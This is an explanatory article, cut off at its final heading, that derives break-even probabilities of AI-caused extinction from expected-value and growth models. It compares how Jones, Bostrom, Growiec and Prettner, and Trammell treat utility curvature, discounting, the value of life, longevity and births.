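# The break-even probability of AI catastrophe: how much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify

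## What a break-even catastrophe probability measures

A break-even catastrophe probability is the chance of catastrophe at which building superintelligence has the same expected value as a stated alternative, such as never building it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work, and catastrophe here means human extinction caused by AI. Building superintelligence has a higher expected value than the alternative only when the true risk is below the break-even probability.

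Economists and philosophers have calculated break-even probabilities since the early 2020s, with very different results. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones found values as low as about 2% if AI speeds up economic growth but does not lengthen lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same short formula but got 97%, because he counted the centuries of life that advanced medicine might add for people now alive.

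### Deriving the formula

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. Decision theorists usually average utility instead of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines utility as a measure of how much someone prefers an outcome, or ought to prefer it, to the alternatives.

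Let S be the value of a successful launch, A the value of the alternative, C the value of catastrophe and p the probability that launching causes catastrophe. Launching then has an expected value of (1 − p)S + pC. Setting this equal to A and solving for p gives the break-even probability, p*:

p* = (S − A) / (S − C)

Most authors give catastrophe a value of zero. Launching is then worthwhile when (1 − p)S exceeds A, and the formula shrinks to:

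p* = 1 − A/S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people alive today can expect to live 40 more years on average. A successful launch would raise this to 50 years, and a catastrophe would kill everyone immediately. The break-even probability is 1 − 40/50, or 20%. Launching yields 0.9 × 50 = 45 expected years if the risk is 10% and 0.7 × 50 = 35 if it is 30%, compared with 40 years without a launch.

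Only the ratio of A to S matters, so the same percentages turn up whatever the unit of value:

| Value of success, relative to the alternative | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1.02 times | 2% |
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 10 times | 90% |
| 35 times | 97% |

The break-even probability rises steeply at first as success gets better relative to the alternative, then flattens. It is less than three percentage points higher when success is 350 times as good as the alternative than when it is 35 times as good. The table can also be read in reverse. Someone who reasons by expected value and would accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe must think success is only about 2% better than going without superintelligence.

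Jones describes setting catastrophe at zero as a free normalisation. Adding the same constant to S, A and C leaves the longer formula unchanged, so catastrophe can have any value as long as the other two are measured from the same point. The substantive assumption is how far catastrophe falls below ordinary life. In the example, zero represents only the loss of everyone's remaining years. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than that, perhaps because it also ends every project and tradition that people hoped to hand on, would give it a negative value. A value of −50 lowers the break-even probability from 20% to 10%. Jones concedes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that their view could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

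### Success, the alternative and whose welfare counts

Three decisions made before looking at any data determine much of the break-even probability: what counts as success, what would happen without a launch, and whose welfare counts. The invented example shows how much each decision can change the result.

In that example, success meant ten extra years and no other benefit. If life after a launch were also twice as good, success would be worth 100 of today's years and the break-even probability would rise to 60%. However, avoiding extinction does not guarantee a good result. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, classify human survival in a permanently and drastically worse state as an existential risk. The formula has only two outcomes and no separate term for such a world, so S has to be an average over all the outcomes short of catastrophe. If half of those outcomes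 brought the full ten years and half brought no gain, S would be 45 and the break-even probability about 11%.

Conditions would probably keep changing without superintelligence. If ordinary medical progress raised average remaining life to 45 years, the break-even probability in the example would fall from 20% to 10%. But Bostrom points out that forgoing superintelligence also has risks, since about 170,000 people already die every day and civilisation faces dangers besides AI. He compares humanity to a heart patient weighing risky surgery against an illness that will be fatal if untreated.

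Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing launching at once with never launching, but developers, like patients facing an operation, could also wait. If they could launch later at a 5% risk, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 years, ignoring deaths in the meantime. Launching today would then be better only if its risk were below 5%, the immediate-launch threshold. A person could consistently prefer a 15% risk to never having superintelligence and still think that risk much too high to accept this year.

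The break-even probability can depend even more on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad only through its effects on people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of all possible future people, whom extinction would prevent from living. If the example also includes ten descendants for each person now alive, each with a life of 80 years if humanity survives, the alternative is worth 840 years per living person and success is worth 850. The break-even probability then falls from 20% to 1.2%. This fall depends on the assumption that success doesn't benefit the descendants. If success also lengthened their lives by a quarter, from 80 years to 100, the break-even probability would return to 20%.

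In an early model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks.

### Mortality, discounting and curvature

Published models use a few standard quantities instead of the invented years. The mortality rate, m, is the chance per year that a person dies. If m stays constant, life expectancy is 1/m, so a rate of 1% a year gives 100 years and 0.5% gives 200. Real death rates rise with age, but assuming a constant rate simplifies the arithmetic. If a launch halved the death rate and changed nothing else, success would be worth twice the alternative, and the break-even probability would be 50%.

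Bostrom's general version adds a weight, q, for the quality of each year. With the subscript 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it, a lifetime is worth q₀/m₀ or q₁/m₁, and so:

p* = 1 − (q₀/m₀) / (q₁/m₁)

This is still 1 − A/S, with lifetimes in place of A and S.

Discounting gives later benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate, ρ, of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year lived today. Bostrom uses this rate only for pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. The chance that the person will have died by then is already included in m. With a constant mortality rate, discounting changes the value of a lifetime from 1/m to 1/(m + ρ). A life expectancy of 100 years is then worth 25 discounted years, and one of 200 years is worth about 28.6. Doubling life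 expectancy therefore justifies a 12.5% risk, compared with 50% without discounting.

Curvature, γ, describes how fast extra amounts of a good lose value as a person has more of it. Economists commonly use a formula with constant relative risk aversion, in which γ stays the same at every level of wealth:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here x is the amount of the good and u(x) is its utility. When γ is 0, every unit adds the same utility. When γ is 1, the formula is undefined, and the logarithm of x replaces it. With γ at 1, an extra 10,000 dollars a year adds about eight times as much utility for someone who lives on 20,000 dollars as for someone who lives on 200,000. With γ at 2, it adds 70 times as much.

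When the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1, the formula gives negative utility that rises towards zero as wealth grows. If extinction is also assigned zero, it ranks above every possible life. Jones fixes this by adding a constant large enough to make life better than death. Utility then cannot exceed that constant, however much wealth grows. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which models households that would block AI development from which others profit, sets extinction at zero without adding the constant. This makes extinction look too mild and understates the households' reason for a veto, so the choice is conservative in that paper. A modeller calculating a break-even probability could not use the same shortcut.

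Growiec and Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth. They find that with realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI if the risk cannot be eliminated. This result holds unless utility has no upper limit.

Curvature can apply to years of life as well as to money. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. Without curvature they ought to be indifferent, since the break-even probability for a doubling is 50%. For values of γ below 1 the formula becomes p* = 1 − (A/S)^(1−γ), and at 0.26, a typical value that Bostrom takes from health economics, the break-even probability for a doubling falls to about 40%. Jones uses values of 1 and above, but his γ applies to consumption rather than years of life, so the values can't be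 compared to judge whether Bostrom or Jones assumes more caution.

### Forecasts and safety limits

*Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave an early informal statement of the break-even idea. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". The only benefit in this bargain is knowledge, without any cures or added wealth. By the formula, a parameter of 2% implies that a world with the answers is about 2% better than one without them.

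Some readers took the 2% for a forecast. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never offered one, then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2% as well. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is the most risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge and the second is his estimate of the actual risk. If he had kept the first at 2% but put the second at 30%, as a commenter on the original post thought he should, he would have had to oppose the bargain. With the figures equal, the Faust bargain alone would leave him indifferent. He still favoured proceeding, with extreme caution, partly because he thought AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, a benefit that the Faust parameter leaves out.

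Forecasts have drawn much more public attention than break-even figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set this beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI. Neither forecast is enough to decide whether to build superintelligence, because the decision also depends on the break-even probability. Hinton's range is far above a break-even probability of 2% but does not exceed one of 20%.

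A forecast must also refer to the same event as the break-even probability it is compared with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of rivalry between states, puts median forecasts of total extinction at around 5%, but uses 15% in its model to cover outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The forecast's time frame and conditions matter too. Growiec and Prettner separate the usual "p(doom)", the chance of extinction within this century, from the chance of extinction given that transformative AI arrives. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of being built, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it is, will report a 10% risk from it. The 20% is the figure to compare with a break-even probability.

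A regulator's safety limit caps the danger that one party may impose on others, and authorities can set it far below the break-even probability. Axios remarks that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, however useful these are. A limit set at the break-even probability would be odd, because the expected gain at that point is zero. In the example with 40 and 50 years, it would permit a one-in-five chance of extinction for no increase in expected life.

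## How much extinction risk economic growth alone could justify

Economists have standard ways to value extra income and a lower risk of death. Jones used both to calculate how much extinction risk faster growth could justify, first in a 2023 working paper and then in the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The paper has a simple model, in which society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI, and a fuller one, in which society adopts the AI permanently or not at all. In both models, the answer depends mainly on the curvature of utility, γ. For AI that raises growth to 10% a year without lengthening lives, the fuller model gives a break-even probability of 35% when γ is just above 1 and 1.9% when γ is 3.

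### The value of a year of life

Jones compares consumption and survival by measuring both in years of consumption. He starts with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life would be $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average.

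Jones takes roughly that value for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each remaining year worth $250,000. Average US consumption is around $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In symbols, the ratio is:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of living for a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. If every dollar added the same utility, v would be 1. In fact v is higher than 1, because people spend their first dollars on food and shelter and their last on things they would miss much less, and someone who loses a year of life loses what all of those dollars buy.

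Jones takes a value of life of 6 from evidence about small risks to individuals and applies it to risks as large as one in three for everyone at once. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same value to argue for large spending on safety.

### Running a dangerous AI for a limited time

In the simple model, each year of running the AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of extinction. Society decides in advance to run it for T years. To keep the mathematics short, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount every year. Consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). Expected welfare is then proportional to:

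e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this whole expression, so they have no effect on the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year makes every later year richer by a fraction g of its consumption. It also creates a chance δ of losing those years, each of which is worth v times its consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and the best moment to stop is when:

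v(c) = g/δ

Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and let v be the value of life measured in years of consumption. If v starts at 6, the first year of AI brings a gain of 0.10 of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, v rises, and society should stop when v reaches 10 because the expected loss then equals the gain.

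How much richer people must be for v to reach 10 depends on curvature. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average and v is 6 today, the value of a year of life is:

- 6 + ln c for log utility (γ = 1)
- 7c − 1 for γ = 2
- 6.5c² − 0.5 for γ = 3

With log utility, society would run the AI until ln c reaches 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. By comparison, US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The increase would take 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ at 2, society would stop after 4.5 years, once consumption had risen by 57%, and accept a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, it would stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

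If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's 6, so society should never start the AI, whatever the curvature. The same is true of any yearly risk above 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones says that both the 1% and the 2% are "completely made up", and the model is very sensitive to them. With log utility, the formula gives a total risk of about 10% when the yearly risk is 1.5%, 33% when it is 1% and 50% when it is 0.5%. Total risk goes up as the AI gets safer because society would run it for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, society would run it for 140 years, and consumption would grow more than a millionfold in that time.

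The 33% is the total risk at the best stopping time, when the gamble as a whole is still favourable, so it is below the break-even probability. Log utility rises from 6 to 10 when consumption grows 55-fold, so the break-even probability for that gain is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For the 57% gain in consumption at γ = 2, it is 5.7%.

The simple model makes the AI look better than it should because it assumes that consumption never grows without it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off and spread the risk over time. With γ at 1.01 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total risk from about 31% to 14%. The change mattered much less when Houlden assumed very fast AI growth, since people who are already very rich gain little from another 2%.

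### A one-time risk for permanently faster growth

Jones's fuller model is closer to a decision about launching superintelligence, because adopting the AI brings a single, immediate chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, permanently faster growth. Without the AI, growth is 2%, the US average over the past 150 years. In the version where AI does not lengthen lives, Jones sets the mortality rate, m, at 1% a year with or without AI. He also sets the discount rate minus the birth rate, ρ − b, at 1%. Births offset part of the discounting because they add people who will enjoy the later years. Together, these rates make utility count for about 2% less with each passing year.

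When γ = 2, utility in each year is 7 − 1/c, where 7 is the utility of unlimited consumption and 1/c is the shortfall from that level. Receiving 7 every year forever, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall shrinks as consumption grows, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary growth of 2% and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI-driven growth of 10%. Total discounted utility is therefore 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 if AI succeeds. The break-even probability is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

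Jones also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately. The table shows his results and adds a row for γ = 1.5, calculated from the same formula.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 1.5 (calculated) | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on γ. If the combined rate were 1% instead of 2%, the break-even probability for 10% growth would fall from 4.9% to 3.5% with γ at 2, but rise from 36% to 50% with log utility (γ = 1). Log utility rises without limit as people get richer, so the gains from faster growth keep getting larger, and a patient planner gives these later gains more weight. When γ is 2, ordinary growth eventually brings people almost as much utility as AI would, so a patient planner gives more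 weight to a distant future that AI would barely improve but extinction would destroy.

Jones deliberately chose a generous figure of 10% growth. If AI raised growth only to 3%, the break-even probability at γ = 2 would be 1.5%. His later work gives reasons to expect growth to rise slowly at first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, hold back the whole economy until nearly all of them are automated. His slides for a talk of the same name use the example of software, which makes up 2% of GDP, so even an infinite supply would make people only about 2% richer. He simulates a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and growth rises gradually from 2.0% to 3.0%. In another, every task improves as fast as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13%.

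Jones adds that the same weak links may bring harm sooner, because a bad actor can do great damage to a whole system by damaging one essential part. In his 2023 model, if the risk of extinction came immediately but growth stayed at 2% for 20 years before rising to 10%, the break-even probability at γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1, a singularity can only take people to that limit. Jones derives a short formula for this case:

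p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ−b+m))

With γ = 2, v = 6, ordinary growth g₀ of 2% and a combined rate ρ−b+m of 2%, the break-even extinction risk is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%. The first fraction is the share of maximum utility that people today lack, since they have 6 out of a possible 7. The second is the share of that gap that would remain under ordinary growth, after discounting later years. If γ is 3 instead, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the break-even risk falls to 2.6%.

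Bounded utility doesn't guarantee caution. At γ = 1.01 utility is bounded, but the limit is 106 and people today have 6, so a singularity would still justify a 93% risk of extinction. The planner is cautious at γ = 2 because people are already close to the limit. With γ at 1 or below there is no limit, and any chance of survival, however small, would justify the gamble. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on values above 1. His discomfort is a reason to doubt log utility in this setting, but it isn't evidence about how people value consumption.

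In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones said that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right when γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, 10% growth delivers two-thirds of the gain from infinite consumption. But the claim is badly wrong near log utility (γ = 1), where the break-even probability is 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

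Jones's 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate the problem as "the Oppenheimer Question": should society develop an AI that would raise growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone? He put the acceptable risk at 33% for log utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. It drops, he explained, because nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and people who are already well off need more years in which to enjoy what they have. The 33% matches the simple model, where the risk builds up year by year. The 2% is right for γ = 3 but less than half of the paper's 4.9% for γ = 2. The slides list no parameter values that would explain this difference, so the paper's figure is the better one to use.

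### The value of life in a stricter model

Growiec and Prettner calculate a much lower acceptable extinction risk than Jones does. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Their planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With γ at 2 and AI growth of 10%, the limit falls below 0.001%, whereas Jones's model allows 4.9% for the same γ and growth rate.

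Most of this gap comes from the value placed on a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and give life at that minimum a utility of zero. Jones instead adds a constant to utility to match the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 with γ at 1.5 and 47,000 with γ at 2. At US consumption levels, the last figure is almost $2 billion per year of life.

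People do not behave as if their lives were worth anything close to that. If the baseline uses Jones's value of 6 and keeps the same growth rates, discounting and curvature, the break-even probability rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% therefore depends on an extremely high value of life and is weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out all but tiny risks. With log utility, where the implied value of life is more plausible, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% extinction risk for 30% growth and about a 20% risk for 10% growth.

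Smaller disagreements about the value of life also matter. For a singularity with γ = 2, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 12.5% if a year of life is worth three years of consumption and 3.8% if it is worth twelve.

### Why poorer people would accept more risk

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so poorer people have more to gain from growth. They also give up less consumption to buy safety, which lowers v. With γ at 2, an American who consumes half the national average has a v of 7 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.5. A calculation from Jones's formula then gives a break-even probability for a singularity of 1/3.5 × 1/2, or about 14%. The same formula gives 7.1% for someone at the average and 3.6% for someone who consumes twice as much:

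| Consumption, relative to the US average | Value of a year of life (v) | Break-even, 10% growth | Break-even, infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 10% | 14% |
| Average | 6 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Double | 13 | 2.4% | 3.6% |

These calculations assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies kept most of the gains, a poor person would face the same risk of extinction for a much smaller reward. The differences between rich and poor also depend on the curvature of the utility function. With log utility, the break-even probability for 10% growth only falls from about 39% at half the average to 34% at double, because a given percentage rise in consumption adds the same utility at every income.

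Jones suggests that poor countries might tolerate more AI risk than rich ones, but his formula gives implausible values at the incomes of the world's poor. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life falls to zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living. Jones mentions an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, may never be less than 1, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. With γ at 2, the formula puts v below 1 when consumption is under about $11,400. The formula can be used to compare middle-income and rich Americans, but not to estimate how much risk people in poor countries should accept.

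The people who build AI may differ from the average person in their attitude to risk as well as in their wealth. Jones points out that if entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that most people would refuse. In these models, γ measures a person's aversion to risk. A developer with log utility (γ = 1) and a customer with γ = 3 could agree on every fact about AI, but the developer's break-even probability would be about 36% and the customer's about 1.9%.

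### The evidence that γ is above 1

Growiec and Prettner say that most published estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, citing work by the economists Robert Hall, Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen. They treat 0.7 to 2 as the reasonable range and choose 1.5. In Jones's model, the break-even probabilities across that range cover most of the possible values. Raising risk aversion from 1.01 to 1.5 cuts the break-even probability for 10% growth from 35% to 10%, and raising it further to 2 halves that probability.

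How people invest and how they save also imply different values of γ, as the economist Philip Trammell describes in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. Investors hold bonds even though stocks have paid much higher returns, which makes sense only if they are extremely risk-averse, meaning γ is very high. Yet people also save while expecting to be richer later. If γ were very high, the extra money would then be worth so little to them that they would have little reason to save. The standard formula uses the same γ for both decisions, and no single value fits both well.

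Accepting a risk of extinction is a third kind of decision. Growiec and Prettner concede that it is unclear how people's wish for steady consumption relates to their prudence about existential risk, and they call the use of the standard formula for this purpose "uncharted territory". The estimates give fair reason to prefer a value of 1.5 or 2 to log utility when the benefit is a moderate increase in income, but they are far too imprecise to show that the acceptable extinction risk is 4.9% rather than 10%.

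### Extending the curve to a 55-fold rise

Estimates of the curvature of utility come from people choosing among existing goods, at incomes that some people already have. A 55-fold rise would take the average American's consumption from $40,000 a year to about $2.2 million. At that level, a year of life would be worth 10 years of consumption with log utility and about 380 if γ is 2. Some people already consume that much, but nearly everyone else is poorer than they are, and they can buy only today's products.

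Trammell illustrates the problem with an imaginary society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that extra horses add less and less to people's lives, and would conclude that utility has a limit. Yet a middle-class person today may be better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. Even if the economists correctly estimated the value of extra horses, they would have underestimated the benefits of growth, because later inventions raised the limit.

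In Trammell's model, consumers spread their consumption, c, evenly over n distinct products, and their total utility is n × u(c/n). If c doubles while n stays the same, people consume twice as much of each product, with diminishing returns. If both double, people consume the same amount of each product but have twice as many products, so utility doubles. If n keeps growing along with c, growth can improve lives without limit even when γ is above 1. The new products must do something new, though. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise the limit on utility, since people could already buy two loaves.

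At γ = 2, Jones's break-even probability would rise from 7.1% to about 16% if a singularity also brought new products that raised the utility limit by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7. But ordinary growth brings new products too, so only those that AI adds or delivers sooner count in its favour. If the limit rose just as much and as soon without AI, the break-even probability would be 6.5%, slightly below the original 7.1%, because extinction would then destroy a better future.

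New products may also explain why people save as though γ were low. If savers expect better things to buy, future money is worth more to them than the standard formula assumes, and economists who ignore this will underestimate γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interest rate is 5%, impatience accounts for 1 percentage point of it, and consumption grows at 2% a year. The standard formula gives a γ of 4/2 = 2. If the range of products also grows at 1% a year, consumption per product grows at only 1%, and the true γ is 4. Trammell's argument therefore implies that extra amounts of today's goods are worth less than Jones assumes, which lowers the break-even probability, but that new kinds of goods are worth more, which raises it. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of Trammell's paper, which concludes that standard models typically understate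 the welfare benefits of growth.

We can't tell from measured growth whether people will get new kinds of goods or more of what they already have. In an example from Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, an economy produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. Food production grows at 5% a year both before and after the invention. Performances increase by only 1% a year, and people gradually spend more of their income on them. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, plus music. Trammell expects that self-replicating robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. An AI that raised growth to 10% a year by producing more of what people already have might justify only the small risks in Jones's table for γ of 2 or 3, while one that barely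 changed measured growth but invented many new kinds of goods could justify much larger risks.

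## How longer lives raise the tolerable risk in growth models

An AI that could raise economic growth to 10% a year could probably also find new medical treatments. Jones adds this to his fuller model by lowering yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5% if humanity survives the launch, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the break-even probability rises from 4.9% to 29.0% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

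### Why extra years count for more than extra income

Extra income does little for people who are close to the upper limit of utility, but an extra year of life gives them another year at that level. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change the number of years people live.

For γ = 2, total discounted utility without AI is 325, as calculated earlier. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate, ρ − b + m, from 2% to 1.5%. At that rate, the maximum utility of 7 every year is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting the shortfall from that maximum, 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7, gives success a value of 458. The break-even probability is therefore 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%.

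Most of the increase in tolerable risk comes from the longer lives. The table adds a column, calculated from Jones's formula, for an AI that halves mortality but leaves growth at 2%.

| γ | Longer lives only | Longer lives and 10% growth | Longer lives and infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 28% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 26% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The curvature of the utility function hardly matters in the first column, although it dominates every calculation about income. For people who discount their own future at 1% a year, doubling their lives lowers the combined rate of discounting and mortality from 2% to 1.5%. A steady stream of utility then becomes a third more valuable, so the break-even probability is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, which matches the figure Jones gives.

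Discounting also limits how much risk longer lives can justify. If nobody ever died, the combined rate would still be 1%, and the break-even probability with 10% growth would be 53%. Bostrom's 97% is based on a 1,400-year lifespan, which would justify a risk of about 50% in this model.

Adding ordinary mortality to Jones's simple model shows more directly that mortality and extinction risk share a unit. A person survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction and m is the yearly risk of dying from other causes, so only the sum of the two risks matters. An AI that added 0.3 percentage points to δ and took 0.5 points off m would make each person safer. The model assumes that, apart from discounting, a person's second century is as valuable as the first. Someone who would tire of life, or who cares mainly about finishing a normal one, should accept less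 risk.

### What happens when the future gets more weight

Discounting the future less lowers the break-even probability if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it if AI lengthens lives. Jones shows this by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% in the case where AI makes consumption infinite. With mortality unchanged, the break-even probability at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. It approaches zero as the combined rate does, because AI would barely improve the distant future that extinction would destroy. If AI halves mortality, the break-even probability at γ = 2 rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, and even at γ = 3 it reaches 91.0%.

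The jump comes from dividing by a very small combined rate. With mortality at 1%, the combined rate is 0.55%, and the future without AI is worth 7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255, or about 1,234. With mortality at 0.5%, the combined rate is 0.05%, and success is worth 7/0.0005 = 14,000. If ρ − b were −0.49% instead of −0.45%, the break-even probability would be 98%. At −0.5%, the value of success would be infinite, and any chance of survival would justify the launch.

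Jones found that last conclusion unappealing when log utility led to it. Higher curvature limits how much utility one person can have in a year but not the number of people, so total welfare can still grow without bound.

Jones specifies only the difference between ρ and b, so suppose the discount rate ρ is 0.55% a year and the birth rate b is 1%. Without AI, births equal deaths and the population is constant. With AI, deaths halve while births continue at the same rate, so the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. It doubles every 139 years and is 148 times today's size after a thousand years. This growth almost cancels the discounting, so 61% of the value of success comes from people living more than a thousand years from now, compared with 0.4% without AI.

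Because the combined rate is so small, the result is also sensitive to small changes in it. The 91% would fall to 78% if the combined rate, both with and without AI, were 0.1 percentage points higher because of background risk, the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation.

### How much depends on births

Jones raises the constant birth rate as a possible objection and answers it with a second example. In this one, N people are born each year, live for LE years and enjoy utility u(c) in each of them, with no discounting. If launching carries a risk of extinction δ, expected welfare is:

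W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

Doubling life expectancy doubles welfare if humanity survives, which justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 50%. For example, with 80 million births a year, the population is 8 billion if people live 100 years and levels off at 16 billion if they live 200.

Jones concludes that permanent population growth is not important to his result. The example does show that longer lives can justify a large risk without such growth, but 50% is far below 91%, and the population still doubles. Total welfare counts the years that people live, so if the number of births halved as lives doubled, the population would stay at 8 billion, W would be unchanged, and longer lives would justify no risk.

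The low-discounting result can be recalculated in the same way. These figures use a 0.55% discount rate, γ = 2 and infinite consumption:

| Population after a successful launch | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Grows by 0.5% a year forever | 91% |
| Grows until it has doubled, then stays constant | 42% |
| Stays constant | 3.1% |

The 29.0% figure has the same weakness. If births fell along with deaths, the combined rate would stay at 2%, and the break-even probability for 10% growth would drop back to 4.9%.

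A constant birth rate is also a strong assumption. At 1% a year, people who live for 100 years have one child each on average, or two per woman. If they live for 200 years at the same birth rate, they have four per woman. The Weizmann Institute's *Universal patterns of aging*, an undated textbook chapter, predicts that longer lives would add little to population in the long term, because old people are past having children. Medicine might extend fertility too, but the model doesn't imply that people would want larger families.

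In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out when an individual's death and human extinction are interchangeable. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of the two risks and has no reason to distinguish between them. A family line is different because births can replace the members who die. If births exactly offset deaths, individual mortality disappears from the family's discount rate and only the extinction risk remains, because extinction leaves nobody to have children.

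Jones's equal treatment of the two risks holds only if the birth rate stays the same when mortality changes. The Markus Academy (2023) summary of his talk ties this equal treatment to a total utilitarian planner. A planner who cares about average welfare instead would ignore population size, so longer lives would again leave the break-even probability at 3.1%. Growiec and Prettner allow for intermediate views by giving population growth a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of one-half, the 91% falls to 47%.

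The 29.0% also follows if the planner counts only people alive now and discounts their future years at 1%. Births drop out of the formula, but ρ − b is still 1%. This approach can't justify the 91%, because without births ρ − b is negative only if later years count for more than earlier ones. If the planner doesn't discount, the figure for people alive now is about 52%.

### What it would take to double a lifespan

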